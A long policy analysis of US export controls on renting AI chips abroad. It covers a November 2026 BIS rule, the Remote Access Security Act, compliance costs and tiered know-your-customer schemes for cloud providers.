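BIS could issue the new rule without withdrawing its old advisory opinions, under which renting out computing power is not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" that position but does not entirely overturn it. Rentals below the threshold, and rentals of chips outside the covered categories, still need no licence under the new section.

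The change-of-use requirement depends on the legal meaning of "in-country transfer". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind these rules, defines it as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A chip in Osaka can therefore be transferred without leaving its rack. An operator might argue that it still uses the chip to sell computing power and that only its customer has changed. BIS can answer that serving a restricted customer above the threshold is a different end use because the regulation now defines it as one.

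The same definition excludes data centers inside the United States. Although the rule refers to data centers "wherever located", it requires a licence only for an export, a shipment between foreign countries or an in-country transfer. Shipping a chip from Taiwan to Texas is an import, and a later change of customer can't be an in-country transfer because Texas isn't in a foreign country. A Chinese developer that an operator in Johor turns away could therefore rent any number of chips in Texas without a licence under this section. An American provider would still have to follow the separate restrictions on helping to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

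Linked data centers could create a partial exception. If an operator runs its Texas and Tokyo sites as one system, the computing power it supplies from Texas might count towards the 12 million TPP, and its next chip shipment to Tokyo might then need a licence. In that case the rule would affect rentals in Texas, but only for operators that also want chips abroad.

Politicians who want to control cloud access have argued that BIS lacks the legal power to do so. Senator Dave McCormick said in December 2025 that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners trained models remotely on American chips (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). A company fighting the new rule could quote him, but his statement fits a licence for renting the chip better than a licence for the chip itself, and courts give little weight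 to what a senator later says about an existing law.

A legal challenge would be difficult. Under the 2018 law, most export controls can take effect without public consultation, and companies cannot challenge them through the usual route for suing federal agencies. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, but it would have to weigh its chance of winning against the risk of suing the agency that decides its licence applications.

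### Exempting recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or advertisements a person sees on a shopping site or social network. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the customer must use the computing power only for these systems and that the exemption comes with reporting requirements.

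This exemption could matter a great deal because many of the largest Chinese renters run recommender systems, including ByteDance for TikTok and Alibaba for its online shops. Without the exemption, BIS would have to review chips used only for low-risk tasks such as choosing advertisements.

But ByteDance and Alibaba also train language models, and can do so on the same chips. Suppose ByteDance rents 10,000 chips and tells the operator that it will use all of them to recommend videos. If it then moves 1,000 H100s to a language model, the exemption no longer covers those chips and the operator needs a licence. The operator may not notice the change. The 2026 experiments on detecting AI training tested methods for distinguishing training from other work, but not for telling one kind of model from another. Recommenders traditionally rely on very large tables of users and products, which produce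 unusual patterns of memory use, but some newer ones use the same kind of neural network as language models.

The word "exclusively" also leaves unclear whether training a language model removes the exemption for the whole lease or only for the chips used to train it. If ByteDance openly uses 9,500 H100s for recommendations and 500 for a language model, counting only the 500 gives 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Counting all 10,000 gives 158 million.

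BIS's claim about security is also open to dispute, because its own list of threats includes "weaponized disinformation", which can spread through social media feeds. In 2024, Congress passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, partly because members feared that China could manipulate what Americans saw there. The exemption makes more sense if BIS is thinking only about chips and military AI, since a system that is good at recommending products is of little use to an army.

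### Ninety days for existing services

Under the rule, data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Tencent's Japanese provider would need one by then unless the exemption applies.

The operator has to obtain the licence, not just apply for it, within the 90 days. A 1995 executive order also gives the government 90 days to decide an export licence application or send it to the president, so even an operator that applied on the first day could run out of time. The public comment period closes on 19 January, which leaves BIS only four weeks to correct the rule before the deadline.

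Under the rule, operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual, since BIS would normally threaten fines for carrying on without a required licence. One explanation is that BIS has less legal power over an existing service. The chips have already arrived, and an operator that keeps the same customer hasn't changed how the chips are used. BIS can't easily call the continued service an export or a transfer, but it can refuse to let the operator have more chips.

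Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions. This grace period does not help an operator whose servers are already running.

### Were earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements about past rentals contestable. The statements matter because an operator could still face questions about those rentals after obtaining a licence for next year.

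The AI Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 licence requirement for chips sent to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad into a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it did.

That guidance settles the matter for chips sent to a Chinese company's subsidiary, but not for chips that an independent operator bought and rented out. As in the dispute over Megaspeed and Alibaba, BIS could argue that a Chinese company was the real recipient, especially if that company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and reserved all of them for their useful life.

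The operator could point to the old advisory opinions. Wiley concludes that the earlier law did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. BIS has also weakened its own case by calling the November requirement "new" and giving existing services 90 days to comply, which would be hard to explain if those services had all been illegal already.

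BIS therefore has a stronger case against an operator that was only nominally independent than against an ordinary cloud company with a Chinese customer. An operator that had evidence of military intelligence work may also have broken the rules, regardless of who owned the chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities covered by the 2018 law, alongside exports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence when a foreign customer rents a chip, even if the chip stays in the United States.

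Under the House text, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would then have to write a rule specifying which customers and chips needed a licence. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees what risk the rule addressed, how it would do so and how it might affect the economy, but it would not need their approval.

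The Senate has its own version, which McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025. McCormick's office describes a narrower bill:

| | House bill | Senate bill | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What BIS could license | Remote access | Remote access | Exports and transfers of chips |
| Customers | Any foreign person | Persons from China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
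| Items | Anything subject to US export law | Items on the Commerce Control List | Advanced AI chips and the products that contain them |
| Kind of service | Access through any network connection | Cloud infrastructure, such as servers, processors and storage | Direct or indirect supply of computing power |
| Data centers in the United States | Covered | Apparently covered | Outside the licence requirement |

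The House bill could apply to a French bank as easily as to a Chinese AI developer. Its text does not limit it to "foreign persons of concern" from the places on the Senate's list, although Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it did. The bill's breadth would let BIS respond to a new threat without returning to Congress, but foreign customers would have to rely on the Secretary not to use the power too broadly.

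The term "foreign person" also leaves a gap, because the 2018 law generally excludes companies incorporated in the United States. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Delaware may therefore not count. It could rent the chips in its own name, and BIS would have to show that its parent abroad was using them. McCormick's office describes the bill as covering persons "from" certain countries, which leaves unclear whether a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore is covered. The November rule handles both cases better because it is based on the ultimate parent.

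The two bills also cover different items. The Senate bill covers items on the Commerce Control List, which are goods that BIS has singled out for control, including advanced chips. The other bill covers "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", a much larger group that includes ordinary American computers and software. The Senate's narrower wording would give cloud companies a clearer idea of what BIS might regulate.

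The Senate version, however, may cover too few cloud services. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed adding Platform as a Service to cover training on managed platforms. This would also cover many ordinary programming tools, so BIS would need to limit the licence requirement by size or purpose. The House bill would avoid this gap because it covers access through any network connection. It might even cover people using a finished chatbot, though it is unclear whether they have "access" to the chip that produces the answers.

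The Senate bill gives three examples of dangerous activities: surveillance that violates human rights, the use of tools for offensive hacking, and training AI models for weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks or systems that escape human oversight. These examples are more specific than the House bill's "serious risk", but BIS would still have to judge a customer's purpose, which a cloud provider often can't see.

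The House definition covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" by a foreign person, which seems to make the customer's state of mind part of the test. A provider would usually know even less about that than about the customer's workload. The bill states that this wording would not make criminal convictions easier to obtain.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0. By mid-November 2026 the bill had passed the House but not the Senate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Congress often passes stalled measures as part of the annual defence bill, but the two chambers would first have to agree on one version of this measure.

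### Arguments over the rule

Supporters of the rule say it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. As Representative Bill Huizenga said during the House debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as an important step. His comment appears in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published the day BIS released the rule.

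The rule closes much of the route through third countries, because all the Chinese leases with published chip counts are well above its threshold. Still, it falls short of Huizenga's principle. Chinese companies can rent hundreds of chips without a licence, apply through their providers for a licence to rent thousands, or look for a provider in the United States. How much their access shrinks will depend largely on how BIS handles the applications.

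Industry lawyers, including Morrison Foerster, have focused on details such as the threshold and how to add up computing power. The rule took effect before anyone outside the government could comment, so operators have to follow it while they wait for answers. CyberScoop notes that agencies often use interim final rules for emergencies, but Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years. BIS could reply that advance notice would have given those companies time to sign more leases. That is a good reason to act quickly on new rentals, but it doesn't explain why existing customers had to wait to learn how BIS would count their chips.

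The rule's authorship has also drawn criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The White House may direct an agency's policy, and outside authorship doesn't make the rule wrong. But BIS has the specialists who classify chips and decide licence applications, and it will have to settle the questions the drafters left open.

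China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. Beijing has shown that it can put pressure on Washington, since its restrictions on rare earths helped to get the affiliates rule suspended in 2025. Washington could reply that giving way again would let China veto any effective export control. The warning is also weak evidence of what China will do, because it doesn't commit Beijing to any particular action.

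The rule is vulnerable to the same kind of bargain. BIS released it on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. An administration that weighs chip controls against trade relations could suspend the November rule too, or keep it and approve most applications.

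The Remote Access Security Act would still leave the administration free to find no risk that requires action. It would give BIS a stronger legal basis and let it cover data centers in the United States, but the Secretary would decide which rentals pose a serious risk. Representative Gabe Amo nonetheless said that the House bill "demands that the administration act".

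## Measuring the burden on legitimate customers and providers

Nearly all the cloud customers that a screening rule covers are harmless, and the burden on them depends largely on how rare dangerous customers are.

### Searching for rare customers

Nobody knows what share of foreign cloud customers is high risk, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose American providers have 100,000 foreign accounts, of which 50 are high risk. A screen based on red flags catches 90 percent of the high-risk accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Now suppose the providers first apply a computing threshold that leaves 500 accounts, 40 of them high risk, and then use the same screen.

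| | Screen every account | Screen only accounts above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts screened | 100,000 | 500 |
| High-risk accounts found | 45 | 36 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 1,999 | About 9 |
| High-risk accounts missed | 5 | 14 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 2 percent | 80 percent |

The threshold spares about 1,990 harmless customers an investigation, but it also causes the providers to miss nine more high-risk accounts. Without it, they would investigate roughly 220 harmless customers for each additional high-risk one they found. That may be acceptable if an investigation means checking a shareholder register for ten minutes, but not if it means freezing the customer's servers for a month.

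Ten of the 14 missed accounts rent too little computing power to reach the threshold. Those ten are probably the least dangerous of the 50 when the concern is AI training, unless they are parts of one larger customer. A threshold would miss nearly all hackers, so the example overstates how well one would work against them.

Even a more accurate screen, one that wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of harmless accounts, would produce about 500 false alarms and 45 correct ones if applied to everyone. For half the alarms to be correct, the screen could flag only about one in 2,200 harmless accounts. Few of BIS's red flags are that rare among honest businesses.

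The example also assumes that the screen works equally well on large accounts, although fast-growing AI companies raise many of BIS's red flags. If the screen wrongly flagged 20 percent of the harmless accounts above the threshold, it would produce 92 false alarms, and 28 percent of the alarms in that group would be correct.

### The official estimate of the cost

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that complying with its proposed rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover or how many accounts they would have to check.

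| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | 25 | 1,837 |
| New accounts each company checks in a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time and cost of one check | 20 minutes, about $39 | 20 minutes, about $39 |
| Cost of all the checks | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Total cost of compliance | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

The 25 companies are a core group of cloud providers. For its low estimate, Commerce assumed that some of them already had suitable procedures, and its figure for the checks matches 20 companies making 100 checks each. For its high estimate, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although it thought most of them probably did not resell cloud services.

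The high estimate therefore counts too many companies, but the low one is harder to believe. The low estimate implies that the whole industry would check about 2,000 new accounts a year. Commerce assesses that four large providers dominate the market, and any one of them would probably have to check more than that.

Neither figure includes the costs to foreign resellers or the sales that providers might lose. Commerce also lacked the data to estimate the benefits in dollars. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that the government had published little about the exact threat nearly a decade after declaring an emergency over cyberattacks. That made it hard to judge whether the cost was justified.

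The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, called the estimate unrealistic. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported that each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The bank figures are a poor comparison for most cloud accounts, because a review that takes at least a month is presumably for a complicated corporate client. No provider would do one for someone renting a single chip.

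One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. Spread over ten years at the 7 percent rate Commerce used, $1 million is about $142,000 a year. If each of the 25 core companies spent that much, setting up the programs would cost a combined $3.6 million a year, 13 times Commerce's low estimate of total costs.

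Banks have made similar complaints about official estimates. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a survey in which banks reported spending an average of 21.41 hours on each report, compared with an official estimate of 1.98 hours. The survey came from a bank lobby group that wants lighter rules, and the two figures may count different work. But if an identity check took even five times as long as Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes, it would cost about $195.

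Identity checks account for only part of banks' compliance costs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that verifying customers' identities made up 29 percent of these costs at 11 banks in 2018. Reporting suspicious and other activity made up another 28 percent.

At Jarvislabs' prices, the $39 that Commerce allowed for a check would rent an H100 for more than 14 hours. Even a $4,500 review would add less than 0.02 percent to a $28 million lease of 1,000 chips.

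### Checking everyone to find a few

Many public comments on the proposal were about who would have to prove their identity. Providers would have to question every customer to find the foreign ones, so the Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that the rule, read broadly, might require identity checks for someone who starts a blog or stores family photographs.

The checks might also miss the intended targets. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned that skilled attackers often steal legitimate credentials and so appear to be American. Attackers also work fast, taking an average of 62 minutes in 2023 to move beyond the first machine they had broken into, according to figures Voci cites from the security company CrowdStrike.

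In 2023 a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks on foreign cloud customers were unlikely to reduce abuse, and predicted that they would enlarge the market for stolen identities. The committee's members come from the industry that would pay for the checks, so its conclusion isn't independent, but the prediction is plausible.

Supporters can reply that a check can help investigators even if it doesn't stop an attack, for example when the attacker used the same false name or payment card at several providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen, the Georgetown researchers, called the identity requirement an important step despite its limitations. A provider could also limit the work of sorting customers by comparing the payment details and IP addresses it already has, and asking for documents only when they conflict. None of these commenters had data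 on how many attacks such records would help solve.

Voci proposed checking only customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from NATO members and other close partners. This would spare a French bank a lot of paperwork. But an attacker who can pose as an American can also pose as a Canadian, so the exemption would work better for large corporate leases, where a false nationality is harder to maintain.

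### Privacy at home and abroad

Some customers have good reasons to stay anonymous. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition gives the example of people living under repressive governments who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt their internet traffic. These users are foreign, so the checks would apply to them if BIS included VPNs in the proxy services it wanted to cover. A provider that couldn't verify them might have to turn them away.

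BIS could answer most of this objection by exempting services such as VPNs. The exemption would not weaken the AI rules, since nobody can train a model on a VPN, but it would weaken the rules against hacking, because attackers use the same services to hide. Anonymity matters much less for large clusters, because a company that negotiates a two-year lease has already identified itself to the provider.

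Keeping the data also creates a risk, because a thief who broke into one provider could take the identity records of all its foreign customers. Collecting less data from small accounts would reduce the amount that could be stolen.

European privacy law is harder to work around. Voci points out that it can protect email and IP addresses as well as names, and that Europe's highest court has struck down one agreement for sending personal data to the United States. The current agreement dates from July 2023. Voci feared that European regulators would see the identity checks as a new way for the US government to access Europeans' data.

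Providers could answer that they already keep billing names and connection logs, and that under the identification program these records would stay with them until an investigator asked for them. The duty to report large training runs would conflict more directly with European privacy law because it would send identifying data to Commerce automatically. However, most of the customers in those reports would be companies, and the law mainly protects individuals. No court has had to settle the question because the proposal never took effect.

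### Small companies and vague definitions

Of the 1,812 telecommunications resellers in Commerce's high estimate, 1,791 are small, with 500 or fewer employees. A $1 million identity system is a minor expense for one of the four dominant providers but could put a hosting company with 20 employees out of business. Voci adds that small providers may avoid looking for abuse on their own machines because finding it can expose them to legal claims.

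The proposal let providers fit their programs to their size, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that this flexibility does little to reassure providers without a safe harbor, a set of steps that guarantees compliance. A cautious small company facing possible criminal penalties would collect more data than it needed.

Voci asked for requirements that vary with a provider's size and risk. Exempting small providers from every check would give hackers an obvious place to go, but it would be much safer to exempt providers with little computing power from the AI rules, because a company with 50 H100s can't host a large training run.

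The vague definitions would have been the easiest problem to fix. The coalition objected that the definition of IaaS depended on the word "predefined", which the proposal never explained. It noted that the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, had read the definition to include web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. There are nearly 200 million active websites, so under that reading even Commerce's high estimate would omit most of the affected accounts.

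Commerce could have published a list of covered services and set a minimum computing capacity for the AI rules. The coalition also wanted to let providers rely on a customer's own certification about its AI model. That would make compliance cheap and predictable. A sensible compromise would be to adopt the standard for chip sellers, who may generally rely on a customer's statement until a red flag appears.

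### What banks' reports are used for

Banks have screened customers for decades, so their record is the best available evidence of what large-scale screening produces. American financial institutions must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when a transaction may involve a crime. They filed 4.8 million reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

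*Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 large banks, gives the most detailed figures on false alarms. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed roughly 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of the reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

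The banks had also labelled about 2.36 million customers "high risk". A median of roughly 6 percent of them became the subject of a suspicious-activity report, and law enforcement asked about only 0.3 percent. The banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work.

The institute lobbies for banks, and its measure understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. They did so more than 63 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, though that figure includes searches for other kinds of report. At least one report concerned the main subject in 88.6 percent of the criminal tax investigations opened that year, but only 11.7 percent of the investigations began with a report. Investigators seem to use the reports much more often to learn about people they already suspect than to find new suspects.

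In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) concludes from these figures that the system doesn't work. His headline comparison is unfair because most of the 28.7 million reports are routine notices of large cash transactions. The 275 is also an estimate of only the tax investigations that began with a suspicious-activity report, although 464 agencies can search the database.

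Anthony's other argument is stronger. If officials mostly want the information once they have a suspect, banks could keep it until an investigator arrives with a warrant. This supports the approach of the 2024 identification program, which would have left cloud customers' names with the provider. The argument is less persuasive against reporting large training runs. A hacking victim may call the police, but nobody is likely to complain about a training run, so officials might never hear of it without a report.

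Cash reports are a closer match for a computing threshold, because both depend on size and require no suspicion. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to access only about 5.4 percent of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Adjusting it would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports filed each year since 2014 by at least 90 percent.

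A fixed computing threshold would become outdated faster than that, though one as high as 10^26 operations would at first produce so few reports that officials could read them all. Finding out which ones were useful would be harder. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) reported that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether banks' reports help them, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports are worth filing.

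### Customers who lose their accounts

A false alarm does little harm to a customer if the provider investigates and clears it, but much more if the provider closes the account to avoid investigating. In the invented example, a provider that closed every account flagged in the full screen would cut off 1,999 harmless customers along with the 45 dangerous ones.

British banks ended 453,230 customer relationships over financial crime in 2024/25, ten times as many as the 45,091 in 2016/17, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). Some of those customers were certainly criminals, but the figures don't show how many were not.

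The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that banks' reasons for turning customers away included general worries about certain groups of customers and the cost of checking them more closely. Many banks had recorded the reason for large numbers of refusals and closures as "other". The FCA said these gaps made it harder to measure the harm precisely.

The share of complaints upheld gives a rough idea of the error rate among customers who complain. Grampian Online reported that Britain's financial ombudsman upheld 36 percent of complaints about account closures, up from around 27 percent. The error rate for all closures is probably lower, because customers with a strong case are more likely to complain.

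American banks have also avoided whole groups of customers. RegReport (2018) describes a GAO survey in which an estimated 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers at high risk of money laundering because those customers attracted closer attention from regulators. The law firm Spencer Fane cites a 2023 Treasury report that called many such decisions "indiscriminate" and "overly broad".

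Cloud providers would face similar incentives. Refusing every small Singapore company with a Chinese founder would be cheaper than tracing their owners, and few of those companies would bring in enough revenue to justify the expense. There seems to be no public count of cloud customers who have lost service this way, so the bank figures indicate a risk but are not a forecast.

### Customers moving to other suppliers

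The 2024 proposal never took effect, and the November 2026 rule is only weeks old, so claims that screening drives customers away are based mostly on argument rather than data.

Feldgoise and Dohmen argued that if only American providers have to report AI training, honest and dishonest developers alike have a reason to rent from foreign ones. They recommended going ahead with the identity checks but delaying the AI reports until allies had agreed to similar rules. Voci saw commercial threats from European governments that favour local cloud companies and from Chinese providers that sell below cost in emerging markets.

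This argument is weaker against the November 2026 rule, which depends on the chips rather than the provider's nationality. A Chinese company that leaves an American provider in Malaysia for a Japanese one in Osaka is still renting American-controlled chips, and the Japanese provider may need a licence too.

Tan warns that data centers in Southeast Asia may respond to American checks by buying Chinese chips. He writes that the region's market for data center space is forecast to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so a change of supplier there could also spread Chinese technical standards. For now, Tan acknowledges, Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. ByteDance and Tencent have also gone abroad to rent Nvidia's chips, which suggests that those chips are hard to replace.

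### Host countries and lost intelligence

Southeast Asian governments have other reasons to object. Tan expects customer checks and restrictions on foreign data centers to reduce host countries' revenue, strain their relationships, and extend American authority over facilities on their soil. He estimates that the region's data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, with much of the computing power reserved for Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years. These figures indicate that a lot of money is at stake, but they don't measure how much the rules will cost. Malaysian operators can also object to the licence exemption for their American competitors.

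The US government may also lose some intelligence on Chinese developers, because its agencies can legally collect data from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, as Tan notes. The value of this intelligence is secret, so outsiders can only guess whether it outweighs the help that the chips give Chinese developers.

The documented leases suggest that American agencies would lose more information in some cases than in others. Oracle's business with ByteDance could give them a legal way to request data. Tencent's leases from Nscale and a Japanese company offer much less opportunity for this, because neither provider is American. Requiring reports from providers would preserve more of this information than refusing licences, because providers would have nothing to report about a customer that can't rent the chips.

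### The limits of BIS

The capacity of BIS is the best documented of these wider costs. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, while its funding roughly doubled. Much of the recent money went towards controls on Russia and a new office for the security of technology supply chains. BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed, and GAO urged it to improve its workforce planning.

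Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April that BIS was losing staff and struggling with licence applications as its duties grew. In July the bureau's head asked Congress for a 147 percent increase for its enforcement unit, according to Govly's (2026) summary of the hearing. More enforcement staff would help BIS inspect data centers but would not necessarily speed up licensing.

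Suppose the providers in the earlier example sent all their alarms to BIS, and an official spent one week on each. The 2,044 alarms from screening every account would keep about 43 people busy for a year, while one person could handle the 45 from screening only accounts above the threshold. Real licence cases would probably take longer, and several departments may have to review them.

These limits delay legitimate customers. An operator in Malaysia that needs a licence can't install its chips until BIS decides, even if all its customers are local hospitals. It may also have trouble getting advice while it waits. In *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Powers (2026) observes that Commerce is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. A large cloud company can hire lawyers to interpret the rules, but a small operator may decide it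 is safer to turn foreign customers away.

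## Combining the criteria in tiers

Most proposals for limiting the burden on ordinary users sort customers into tiers. Every customer gets a light check, such as confirming an email address and a payment method. Customers who rent a lot of computing power must prove who they are and who owns them. The proposals require the provider to report a customer to the government, or require a licence, only when the size of the rental, the customer and the purpose together suggest risk.

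Requiring all three criteria spares many harmless customers, but a dangerous one then needs to hide only the easiest of the three to avoid being flagged. It can split a large rental into smaller ones, hide its parent company or lie about its work.

The US rules already contain parts of such a scheme. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks for every foreign customer, as a bottom tier, and reports on the largest training runs. The November 2026 rule combines criteria for size (a threshold of 12 million TPP), customer (a headquarters test) and purpose (an exemption for recommender systems). Its only measure between leaving a customer alone and requiring a licence is the duty to investigate customers' owners.

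### Full checks for the largest users

Egan and Heim (2023) set out the most detailed tiered scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They would combine light checks for all customers, under Trump's 2021 order, with full identification for those that use as much computing as it took to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 15 million hours on an H100, which would cost roughly $47 million at Jarvislabs' price for large clusters.

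The full checks would apply to both American and foreign customers, so providers would not have to separate the two at this level. The need to separate them was a weak point of the 2024 proposal. However, the government would probably need new legislation to cover Americans, because the emergency powers behind the 2021 order concern foreign persons.

The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into a running total of operations. It would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and complete the identification checks before the customer reached it. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Large contracts usually state how many chips the customer wants and for how long, so the provider could often do the checks before signing.

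The provider would collect proof of incorporation and lists of directors and board members. For beneficial owners and key staff, it would also collect dates of birth, nationalities and government identification numbers, none of which the 2024 proposal required. The customer would explain in general terms what the computing was for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

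A report to the government would follow only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include:

- a place on a US restricted-party list
- an owner based in a country of concern, or a director affiliated with a research institution there
- connections from such a country, or large amounts of data going to or from it
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for far more computing than developers use for the most advanced models

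Several of these criteria would catch honest companies, such as one with a director who also teaches at a Chinese university. But a report does much less harm than a refusal. Egan and Heim would require a licence only for companies on the Entity List that wanted more than the threshold amount.

They expected the burden to be low because most customers would use far less than the threshold and a handful would use far more. Some of today's Chinese renters are in between, such as INF Tech, whose cluster could pass GPT-4's total within months but would need more than a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. A running total also counts experiments and failed attempts, which Egan and Heim say can bring a developer's total to between two and four times the computing used in the final training run. A customer could therefore reach the threshold while developing a model whose final training run used only a quarter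 to half that much computing.

In their December 2023 comment to BIS, Heim and Egan accepted the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order and proposed a way to monitor smaller users. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much computing customers in each region had contracted for. A jump in small Chinese rentals might mean developers were splitting up large jobs, or sending minor ones abroad to free their own chips for training. The totals would also have helped show how much computing power Chinese companies rent, but they would have counted a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary under Singapore unless providers sorted customers by ultimate parent.

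### Other versions

In a 2024 version of the scheme, Heim and colleagues would give providers four jobs: protecting AI models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. A provider could report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending all its usage data. For customers in allied countries, it could report to the customer's own government, which might reduce the conflict with European privacy law.

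Heim and colleagues also include companies that train models in their own data centers. Such a company is both customer and provider, so it has little reason to report itself. They suggest outside inspections and whistleblower protections. The government would need new powers to make providers stop a training run.

Tan starts from the customer, with the strictest checks for listed companies and audits based on size for everyone else. He also mentions limiting the restrictions to chips barred from export. That would exclude video streaming and file storage, which don't need advanced AI chips, without anyone inspecting what customers were doing.

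*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes a stricter proposal, under which governments could halt dangerous training runs anywhere in the world. Providers would deny large amounts of computing to unverified customers, and regulators would inspect providers' records. The top tier is a ban on training above a compute limit, so a developer's nationality and purpose would matter little. The ban would avoid the hardest judgements about customers, but it would also stop American developers and require an international agreement that nobody has negotiated.

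Not everyone agreed that Chinese customers needed a special tier. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, which Georgetown's CSET submitted to BIS, advised against controls on American companies renting computing power to Chinese ones. It argued that the 2023 chip rules had already dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese cloud companies' own data centers abroad. That argument is weaker now that independent operators have signed deals to lease thousands of chips to ByteDance and Tencent.

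| Scheme | Who checks | When full checks begin | What goes to the government | Who adds up a customer's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Cloud providers | At GPT-4's training total, or 10^26 FLOP in the later comment | Customers that match a high-risk profile; regional totals; licence applications for listed companies | Providers, by comparing customers privately |
| Heim and colleagues | Cloud providers and companies with their own data centers | When a customer can train a frontier model | Foreign customers' large training runs; suspected violations | Providers, by comparing customers privately |
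| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Providers, with inspections by regulators | At a limit that experts would revise, with 10^25 FLOP as one example | Providers' records, when regulators inspect them | Regulators, with help from registries that track chips and users |
| Tan | Cloud providers | At any size for listed companies; above an unstated threshold for others | Licence applications, with BIS reviewing only frontier-scale clusters | He does not say |

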